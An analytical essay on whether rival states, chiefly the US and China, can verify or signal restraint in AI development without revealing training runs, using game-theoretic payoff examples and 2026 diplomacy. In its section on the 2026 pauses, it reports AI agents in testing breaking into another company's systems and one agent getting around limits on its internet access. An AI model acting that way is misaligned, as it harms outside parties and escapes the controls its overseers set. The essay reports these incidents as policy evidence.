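# Whether rival states can show restraint in AI development without disclosing their training runs

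## What restraint in AI development is, and what a rival would need to know

A state shows restraint in AI development when it forgoes or slows development that it could carry out. A state that lacks the chips for a large project is not showing restraint by not starting it. Restraint is a practical question for the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI systems and whose governments both speak of the risks. Either government might accept a limit if it knew that the other was keeping to the same one. But neither can easily check the other's conduct or show its own, because the most direct evidence is in the training runs that produce AI models, which also contain methods, data and other information that a rival could use.

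How much evidence a rival would need depends on what the state has promised. To check a limit on the size of computations, a rival would need different facts than to check a ban on certain abilities, and some of these facts are much easier to establish.

### Training runs and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers in a computation called a training run. They start with random values, then repeat the same step many thousands of times: they feed the model data, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

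Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a collection of trillions of words. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a proof or a piece of software. A checking program or another model grades each attempt, and the training makes the behaviour that led to successful attempts more likely. Developers can add more reinforcement learning to a finished model months later, so a training run has no fixed end, which makes runs hard to count under a treaty.

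Developers run the arithmetic on AI chips, specialised processors that carry out many multiplications at once. They install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, along with the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. Chips that share one pre-training run must exchange results constantly, so developers tend to put them close together. The chips can be farther apart in reinforcement learning, because much of the work consists of copies of the model making attempts independently.

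Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a run uses. For ordinary language models engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of training text

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, two to process the fragment and four to work out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of text would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, so 50,000 of them would finish in about 52 days, and 25,000 in about 104. Regulators already use thresholds of this size. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets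 its threshold at 10²⁶.

AI progress depends on methods as well as compute, because better methods let developers get a better model out of the same number of operations. AI researchers find those methods, and AI models now do a growing share of this work, including writing the code for experiments, running them and suggesting changes to the training procedure. If models came to do most of it, progress could speed up without any new data centre.

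### Four limits, and the fact behind each

The easiest limit to write down is a compute threshold, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival would have to establish that no such run took place on any chips the state controls or rents. It would need to know where the large clusters are, what each one computed, and whether several smaller jobs were parts of one large run. It could not check only the chips inside the state's borders, because firms can also use data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres outside China. A threshold also doesn't cover every way to build a strong model. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training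 their own models on the outputs of better ones. This takes far less compute than starting afresh. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

A slower pace is harder to identify. A state might promise something measurable, such as a minimum interval between large runs or a cap on how many chips it adds each year. Without such a number, the rival has to establish how fast the state would have gone if it had promised nothing. Engineering trouble, a shortage of chips and deliberate delay all look the same from outside. For example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip that Chinese buyers can import under licence. He said the Chinese were building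 up their own chip industry, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times ran as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Few orders would also fit a country that was slowing down, or one that had found other suppliers.

Under a ban on automated AI research, the rival would have to establish that nobody in the country is using AI models to do that research. The research uses the same chips and software as ordinary commercial service, and a request to repair training code looks much like any other programming job. It can also consist of many experiments too small to stand out. The two states would first have to agree on when an AI model counts as a researcher rather than an assistant. The evidence would then be in laboratories' internal records, so this limit is probably the hardest of the four to observe from outside.

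A capability limit addresses the danger most directly by prohibiting, for instance, any model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. A rival would need to know what the known models can do and whether unknown ones exist. Even the first is hard to establish. Developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it, so a state could exceed the limit by accident. A test shows only what the model did with particular instructions and tools, and a more skilled user may get more out of it later.

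All four are claims that something is not happening anywhere in a country. A single hidden run would make such a claim false, however many compliant runs had been checked. A verifier, the state or body that does the checking, can therefore only lower its estimate of the chance of a violation. How far the estimate falls when a search finds nothing depends on the detection probability, the chance that the method would reveal a violation that is taking place. Suppose the verifier puts the chance of a hidden run at 20 per cent and uses a method with a detection probability of 50 per cent. If it finds nothing, its estimate drops only to about 11 per cent. With a detection probability of 90 per cent, the estimate would drop to about 2.4 per cent.

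The state under scrutiny may not have the information its rival needs, because private companies do most of the training and a government can vouch only for what they tell it. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, made a similar point about the much smaller issue of AI accidents. He told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could notify each other of serious incidents, they would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report them.

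### Capacity, conduct and intention

A state's capacity is what it could do with its chips, electricity, engineers and chip factories. Its conduct is what it does with them. Its intention is what it would do next, particularly if its rival held back. A satellite photograph of a data centre is evidence of capacity. It does not establish conduct, because the same building can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and it cannot show intention, which leaves no physical trace.

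The four limits govern what a state does and what it produces, but much of what a rival can see from afar is capacity, and this mismatch causes a good part of the difficulty. A state can reduce the problem by giving up capacity. With fewer chips under its control, it can commit fewer violations, and the rival has less need to know what the remaining chips are doing. But a state that keeps its clusters intact can comply fully today and start a large run next week. The rival therefore also cares whether it faces a restrained state, which prefers mutual restraint to a race, or a racing state, which would race even if its rival held back, though the two may behave identically for a while.

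Governments have different tools for these doubts. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping to a stated limit. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and meetings between experts, lower the risk that one side misreads an accident or an exercise. They don't require a stated limit and aren't designed to detect cheating. Signalling is how a state shows its intentions. A declaration of peaceful aims doesn't help a rival distinguish a racing state from a restrained one, because either can make it just as easily. Shutting down a large cluster for a year would help if a racing state could not accept the delay, whether or not any treaty required the shutdown.

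### What a disclosed training run would give away

The most direct form of verification would be for the developer to give an inspector the code, data, logs and finished model from a training run, along with access to the machines. The inspector could then count the operations and test the model, but would also learn most of what the developer knows.

- Methods: the training code, the order and settings of each stage, the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. The record of failed experiments belongs here too, since it would spare a rival the cost of repeating them.
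- Data: which sources the developer used, how it filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them, along with any confidential or classified material among them.
- Model design: the number of parameters and their arrangement, and the weights themselves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can use the model without training it.
- Capability: what the model can do and where it fails, possibly long before release, including skills of military or intelligence value.
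- The cluster: its location, its chip count, and the weak points in its power supply, cooling, network and computer security.

How much this list overlaps with what a verifier needs depends on the limit. A compute threshold is a single number that reveals little about methods, but the evidence behind it reveals more. A capability limit is harder to verify without exposing secrets, because the capability is itself one of them. Even modest exchanges face this problem. Triolo told VOA that the durability of a channel for reporting AI incidents would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

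### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

That channel is the main product of a year of summits. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in three sentences. The two sides set up a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", planned the next exchange for November, and agreed on a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has nearly the same wording but replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology. Neither text limits AI development or provides for verification.

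The dialogue is part of the trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead it and held a first session during the consultations of 20 to 23 September, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent suggested that later sessions could take up uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, as Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would trigger the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the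 relationship can bear. In VOA's account, he described dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, which seems accurate.

On 10 November Bessent set out Washington's aims for the next round, saying he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This proposal comes closest to verification of anything on the diplomatic record, because tests can show what a model can do. But exchanging testing methods does not oblige either state to test a given model, share the result or hold the model back.

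Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua called "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). Trump said both leaders saw safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" as positive. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

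A more specific commitment emerged a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The commitment appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The commitment restricts only how armed forces use AI, so both countries could honour it fully and still train models as large and as fast as they liked.

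Washington objects that slowing down would give up the American lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading". In the same article, he put the lead at a year or a year and a half, said that some people put it at two, and ruled out sharing: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In Shenzhen he also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent told CNBC that the lead of American laboratories is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models.

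Beijing has not explicitly rejected a slowdown in AI development, but it objects to the measures proposed alongside it. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that argued for a global slowdown and for continued limits on chip sales to China. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and did not address the pace of development. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo later welcomed the dialogue with Washington but said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

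Most of this is about who would be ahead during a slowdown, which even a perfect method of checking would not settle. But Trump's refusal to "open it up" concerns disclosure itself, and would apply to inspections even under a limit he liked. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that if the United States wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to advanced compute, Beijing will ask what that cooperation is supposed to look like. As long as the restrictions hold down Chinese capacity, Washington also cannot easily tell whether China is going slowly by choice.

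## Why two restrained rivals may still race

Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint and still race, because neither will hold back on trust alone. International relations scholars call this kind of problem a security dilemma. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe it as conflict between states whose aims are compatible but which wrongly distrust each other. Most of the theory grew out of work on armies and missiles. Applied to AI development, the argument has five premises:

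1. Each state prefers mutual restraint to a race.
2. Neither knows whether the other does.
3. Neither can see whether the other is holding back.
4. A racing state would make the same promises as a restrained one.
5. A state that holds back while its rival races pays a very high price.

If all five hold, the two sides can enter a race that neither wanted and that better information would have prevented. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies this reasoning to those two countries.

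### How far the premises hold

The preference for mutual restraint has the least evidence behind it. Writing about nuclear weapons, Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that both sides have to want an agreement before anyone can make it enforceable. He saw no such openness in Washington, Beijing or Moscow. The Cold War rivals began serious talks only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and a government that looks eager to negotiate also invites demands for concessions on other disputes. Some Chinese strategists may regard coordination itself as a trap. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the writer recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Goldstein and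 Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect Beijing to refuse any slowdown that would leave it permanently in second place.

Wagman thinks the two governments could agree on narrower limits. Neither would gain from losing control of an AI system that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster. The premise is therefore more plausible for a limit on a particular danger than for a general slowdown, which Trump rejected in September.

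The claim that each side is unsure of the other's preferences has better support. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose AI models make a rival's intentions harder to read, because a state can easily turn a civilian model to military use. Preferences also change, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the type shift problem. Officials leave, and those who stay may want more as their country becomes more powerful. The United States will have a new president in January 2029, and Trump's promises are weak evidence of what that president will want.

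Each government can see some of the other's conduct, because it can read what the other's companies publish and watch data centres being built. In the example below, a detection probability represents this partial visibility.

A racing state has at least as much reason as a restrained one to promise restraint, since it gains more if its rival slows down. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Either government could have agreed to this whatever it planned for AI development.

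How much a deceived state loses depends on who is ahead. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill from and poorer methods to steal. If so, the United States would lose less by holding back alone than its officials fear. A Chinese slowdown would do much less to slow the United States, because American laboratories depend far less on Chinese models. Either side would lose more if AI systems came to speed up AI research, since a small lead could then grow into a large one.

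### A worked example

The following payoffs describe a restrained state. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 3 | −4 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

A racing state has the same payoffs except that it gets 4, not 2, from racing alone. It races whatever it expects its rival to do. The restrained state's choice depends on p, the probability it gives to its rival holding back:

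Holding back: 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4

Racing: 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 7p − 4 ≥ p + 1, which means p ≥ 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The threshold is high because a state loses 5 points if it trusts a rival that races, but only 1 if it races against a rival that holds back. It therefore needs odds of at least five to one that the rival will hold back.

Now suppose both states are restrained, but each puts the chance that the other is restrained at 0.7. Even if each is sure a restrained rival would hold back, it expects a payoff of 7 × 0.7 − 4 = 0.9 from holding back and 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 from racing. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by holding back.

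Even a much smaller chance than 30 per cent of facing a racing state can be enough to start a race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modelled two states that almost certainly prefer to stay unarmed as long as the other does, but each has a tiny chance of being a type that always arms. Under some conditions the only equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither side gains by departing, is an arms race. In the working-paper version, they call the cause a multiplier effect. The most nervous states arm because of the small risk, somewhat calmer ones arm because the nervous ones will, and so on.

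An announcement of restraint does not help in the example. Both kinds of state would make it, so the chance that the rival is restrained after it has spoken is

0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7

To raise the probability that a rival is restrained from 0.7 to 5/6, evidence has to be at least 2.14 times as likely to come from a restrained rival as from a racing one. A probability of 0.7 means odds of seven to three, and multiplying those odds by 2.14 gives about five to one, which is a probability of 5/6. The same threshold applies whether the evidence is a monitor's report, a public gesture or a pause in training.

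Take the monitor first. Suppose there is a trial period before the two states decide, and a racing state already starts a forbidden training run during it. The monitor has a detection probability d and never raises a false alarm. A restrained rival always gets a clean report, and a racing one gets it with probability 1 − d. After a clean report, the state holds back if

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3(1 − d)) ≥ 5/6

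0.3(1 − d) ≤ 0.14

d ≥ 0.53

A monitor that catches just over half of all violations would be enough. False alarms make the task harder. Suppose that each state's monitor wrongly accuses a restrained rival 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other monitor. A restrained rival now gets a clean report with probability 0.95, which by itself raises the requirement only to about 56 per cent. But the rival has a monitor too. Even a restrained rival will race if its own monitor raises a false alarm, so it holds back with a probability of only 0.95. The chance that it is restrained must therefore reach (5/6) / 0.95, or about 0.877:

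0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3(1 − d)) ≥ 0.877

0.3(1 − d) ≤ 0.093

d ≥ 0.69

Most of the increase, from 56 to 69 per cent, comes from the chance that the rival makes a mistake. Even with a monitor that meets the requirement, at least one of two restrained states will get a false alarm about one time in ten. When that happens, usually only one state gets the false alarm, and the other is left holding back alone. If false alarms are more frequent than one in six, no detection probability is high enough. This is a strong reason to let a state explain a suspicious finding before its rival acts on it.

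The requirement also depends heavily on how much trust there is at the start:

| Initial chance that the rival is restrained | Detection needed without false alarms | Detection needed with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 94% |

A state also needs less evidence if it has less to lose by holding back alone. If holding back alone had a payoff of −1 instead of −4, the threshold would fall to two in three, and two states at 0.7 would hold back without any monitor. Good computer security, strong defences and the ability to catch up quickly could all reduce the loss. The example leaves out the harm that monitoring may do. Monitoring may expose the state being monitored, a risk central to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's model of arms control, and learning a rival's capability may speed up the race.

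### When words alone carry information

Game theorists call a costless announcement cheap talk, and some of them think it can be useful. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two states can talk before deciding whether to arm. If states that always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which talking brings the chance of an arms race close to zero. Talk can help there because nearly all states want the same outcome and the main danger is that they fear each other. It is less reassuring when a rival is 30 per cent likely to be a racing state, because such a state wants its promise of restraint believed so that it can race while the other side holds back.

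Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* argues that adversaries' words alone change beliefs because a threatened state can do more than give in or fight. It can mobilise troops, for instance, or adopt policies that drain the other side's resources. A hostile statement is informative because it risks provoking such a response. Friendly statements are less informative, since a racing state that hopes its rival will slow down has good reason to sound friendly.

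*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which leaders can reveal a real wish to cooperate by announcing it, provided that firms under strong competitive pressure make costly adjustments in expectation of cooperation. In AI, an announced limit on large training runs might lead chipmakers to cut production and investors to withdraw money from data centres. A state that announced a limit but intended to keep racing would then damage its own project. This works only if firms believe the announcement and are free to act on it. A government that pays for data centres itself, or privately tells companies to carry on, could avoid most of the damage.

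### Signals that a racing state would find too expensive

If words don't help, a state can do something that a racing state would not. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the test "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) draws the standard distinction between tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break a commitment, usually at the hands of their own public. They sink costs when they take a costly step at once, such as mobilising troops, and bear the cost whatever they do afterwards. Fearon was concerned in large part with threats. Sunk costs work badly for promises of restraint, as the troop example shows.

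Suppose a state can win its rival's trust by giving up resources, after which a restrained rival holds back. A restrained state that pays expects 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. Without the signal it gets 1, so it will pay up to 1.4. A racing state that pays expects 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, because it will take advantage of a trusting rival. It will pay up to 2.1. Any price that a restrained state would accept, a racing state would accept too. Patell and Guest reach this result for a state that expects overwhelming power from AI: an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted, so it will copy the gesture and wait. (By restraint they mean a promise not to use such power against other countries' survival, which is a different commitment from slowing development, but both face the same imitation problem.)

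A signal of restraint works only if a racing state would lose more by sending it than a restrained state would. In the example, a racing state must lose more than 2.1 and a restrained state less than 1.4. Shutting down a large cluster for a year might qualify if the delay hurt a racing state that much more.

Tying hands is better in principle, because an honest state never incurs the penalty. In the example, a penalty of more than 1 point for breaking the promise would be enough, since racing alone would then bring a state less than the 3 points it gets from mutual restraint. But it is hard to find anyone to impose the penalty. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that leaders can tie their hands more easily to a threat than to a promise of cooperation. Voters often punish a leader who backs down from a foreign rival, but they have less reason to punish one who goes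 back on a concession to it. Experiments find that the penalty for breaking an assurance is weaker than the penalty for failing to carry out a threat, or absent. An American president who abandoned a pause in AI development because China might be cheating would probably meet with more approval than anger. Foreign governments could impose penalties too, but a state that had won a decisive lead might no longer care about them.

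*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI and adds two types of cost. A state incurs instalment costs over time, whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them through later conduct. Most of the table's examples come from the brief, but the deposit comes from Patell and Guest. The last column applies the test of imitation.

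| Type of cost | Possible form in AI | Could a racing state imitate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public commitments to test models, votes in international bodies | Easily, unless someone can punish a breach |
| Sunk costs | Licensing rules, large testing facilities | Yes, and the facilities would help its own developers |
| Instalment costs | Continuing verification, accounts of how data centres use their chips | Only if it can hide the forbidden run from those accounts |
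| Reducible costs | More interpretable models, or assets that the state forfeits if it breaks its promise | Interpretable models, yes. A deposit, only if cheating is worth more than the deposit |

The more persuasive signals are also more demanding. Accounts of chip use are persuasive mainly because they allow someone to catch a violation, so they are as much verification as signalling. A deposit needs a holder whom both governments trust and who could keep it from the more powerful of the two. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals but acknowledge that governments have almost no experience using them this way.

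Yoder identifies shifts in power as another obstacle. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, so its rival can infer little from its good behaviour about what it will do later. In AI, each government can see the other as the rising one. Washington sees China catching up, while Beijing has to consider that the United States might use automated research to pull away. Restraint can also expose a state to third parties. A country that caps its training runs to reassure one rival may weaken its defences against everyone else's AI-assisted hackers, so even an honest state may hesitate.

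### Building trust in stages

The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more hopeful. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. An untrustworthy state gives up more by cooperating, because it forgoes a chance to exploit the other side as well as risking exploitation itself. Two states can therefore begin by cooperating on something important enough that a racing state would rather exploit the other at once, but not so important that a restrained state would find cooperation too risky.

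The numbers above show how large that first step would have to be. Suppose the two states play the example game twice, first with every payoff multiplied by a weight w and then at full size, and that each holds back the second time only if the other held back the first time.

- A restrained state expects 0.9w + 2.4 if it holds back in the first stage and 1.7w + 1 if it races. It prefers to hold back as long as w is below 1.75.
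- A racing state expects 0.9w + 3.1 if it pretends to be restrained and 3.1w + 1 if it races at once. It prefers to race at once when w is above about 0.95.

Between 0.95 and 1.75, the first stage shows what kind of state each one is. A first step that carries much less weight than the main decision does not fully separate the two kinds, since a racing state would at least sometimes cooperate at first to gain later. This rules out many easy first steps in AI. Beijing or Washington would learn little from a joint one-month pause if the goal were a ten-year cap on training compute. Either would learn more from a half-year halt in all large runs, especially if both thought half a year could decide the race.

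Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired participants at random for two rounds and gave each person either benign payoffs, which made cooperation attractive, or payoffs that made exploitation attractive. Participants knew their own type but only the probability of the other person's. The first round's stakes ranged from a fifth of the second round's to twice as much. As Kydd's model predicts, first-round cooperation was a better sign of a benign player when the stakes were higher. Fewer than 60 per cent of first-round cooperators were benign when that round was worth little, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest stakes, though fewer benign players risked cooperating at that level. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first had medium stakes.

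Cooperation was nevertheless much rarer than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at medium stakes. Their task was also easier than the one in the AI example, because a benign player in the second round needed to be only 50 per cent sure that the other would cooperate, rather than 83 per cent. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for governments, which have intelligence services, may well read signals more carefully, and have much more to lose.

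In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed another staged approach, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state announces a small unilateral step, invites its rival to respond, and carries out the step on time whatever the rival does. It takes larger steps if the rival responds, but always keeps enough strength to defend itself. In AI, the United States might announce that no American company would start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP for three months, then extend the period if China did something similar. The AI Futures Project comes close to this approach in suggesting that the United States start pacing AI development on its own, then tighten its rules if China regulates too and relax them if China speeds up.

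Osgood's early steps are easy to copy, so they reveal little about a state's intentions, but each step limits what a state can lose if it misjudges its rival. As the steps grow, a state that is secretly racing has to give up more to keep pretending to show restraint. But the approach depends on each side seeing whether the other has responded, and Washington could not be sure whether a three-month gap in Chinese training was real.

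### The pauses of August and September 2026

American companies stopped some training in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

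In late September OpenAI went further, saying it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

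Chinese officials could learn from this that the companies were able to interrupt major projects at short notice, and that their managers took the danger seriously enough to accept delays. An official who had thought American laboratories would never stop for anything had reason to reconsider.

The pause was much weaker evidence that the United States was a restrained state. A racing company would also stop a run whose agents attacked outsiders, because a model it cannot control threatens its own business. Suppose a company in a restrained country would pause after such an incident 90 per cent of the time, and one in a racing country 75 per cent of the time. The pause is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the restrained country, far below the 2.14 that the example requires, and it raises the probability of restraint from 0.7 to about 0.74. These percentages are invented, but any plausible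 pair has the same problem, because the accident explains the pause quite well even if nobody wanted mutual restraint.

Beijing also had to rely on the companies' own statements, because they invited no one from China to confirm that the chips were idle or had not been moved to other development work. The August pause was short compared with the lead that Trump claims. The September pause had no fixed end and covered more activity, so OpenAI was giving up more to signal restraint, but it alone would decide when to end the pause. Washington had not ordered any of these pauses, and Trump opposed a slowdown. Beijing could therefore draw conclusions about two companies at most, while their competitors and government remained free to continue AI development.

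The companies' motives could be read in several ways. Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether a call to slow down serves the competitive interests of the companies already in front, although she also thinks the events of September made the safety concern harder to dismiss. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* gives an economic explanation for conduct that Anthropic justifies on safety grounds. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, before it released models it described as frontier models. The accusation may be unfair, but a sceptical Chinese analyst could easily find it. Yoder regards such ambiguity as a general weakness of reassurance, because the other side cannot tell which goal a cooperative act serves.

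An earlier case could even have alarmed Beijing. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities and gave access only to selected technology partners. Anthropic had already trained the model and was restricting only its use. A rival government would have learned that an American company had a powerful cyber capability and was sharing it with partners of its choice.

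China's hostile public response to Amodei's call for a slowdown is consistent with its government not having changed its mind about American intentions. But this is weak evidence, because state media might have written the same thing even if officials had privately been impressed. A pause would have been more convincing if it had come from Washington without an accident to explain it, had lasted long enough for the United States to lose part of its lead, and had been something China could confirm.

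### A state that expects to win for good

All of this assumes that both states want restraint. A state may not want it if it expects the winner to gain a lasting monopoly on powerful AI. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the winner could get its way in every field indefinitely. Better signals would not solve the problem in this case, because the rival's suspicions of such a state would be correct.

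A state can prefer racing alone without being very confident that it would win a monopoly. In the example, a restrained state gets 2 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. Suppose it comes to believe that racing alone might instead bring a monopoly worth 12. It will prefer to race alone if it puts the chance of that at more than 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent the expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3, the same as from mutual restraint. A state that is certain of the monopoly would give up as much as 7.7 to deceive a rival, up from 2.1, while an honest state would still give up only 1.4 to be believed.

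Fear of the other side's monopoly has a similar effect on the rival. If holding back alone meant permanent subjection, with a payoff of −49, a restrained state would need to be 98 per cent confident that its rival was also holding back. A monitor without false alarms would need to detect racing with a probability of about 95 per cent, and false alarms in more than about 2 per cent of cases would make restraint impossible.

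Patell and Guest doubt that powerful AI is certain to give a country a decisive advantage. The country would still have to limit the damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a tolerable level, which would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. An adversary may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary. Each of these doubts reduces the reassurance it needs, so modest signals could matter even if they would not reassure an adversary that was certain of the worst.

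If a state does expect a monopoly from racing alone, verification can still help by deterring it from cheating. The racing states in the example prefer mutual restraint, worth 3, to a race by both, worth 1, and are tempted only by the chance to race alone, worth 4. Suppose each would start racing as soon as it detected a violation, before the violator had gained anything. Cheating would then bring 4 if undetected and 1 if detected, so a detection probability above one third would make it worse than restraint. That threshold rises to about 82 per cent if racing alone is worth 12, and to 98 per cent if it is worth 100. Neither state has to believe in the other's good intentions. Wagman uses the same reasoning in her proposal, which aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the better choice.

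Deterrence fails if a state prefers an open race to mutual restraint because it expects to win even if its rival races at full speed. Neither monitoring nor signals would change that state's choice, though monitoring would still help its rival avoid being the only one to hold back. Goldstein and Salib suggest changing the payoffs with an American threat to throttle China's AI progress if Beijing refuses a deal. If the confident state is the United States, the same approach would require China to have a comparable threat.

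Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly claimed that it expects a permanent monopoly. Trump's and Bessent's statements about the American lead are consistent with wanting to win outright, or with accepting a limit on both sides if the US could stay ahead. Chinese officials have to plan without knowing which of these the US intends.

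## Why states refuse to open their training runs

Two restrained states could avoid a race by letting each other monitor their training runs. The monitor in the earlier example did no harm to the state it watched, but inspectors who can tell whether a training run breaks a limit will usually learn other things too. The inspected state has to consider what its rival will do with that information.

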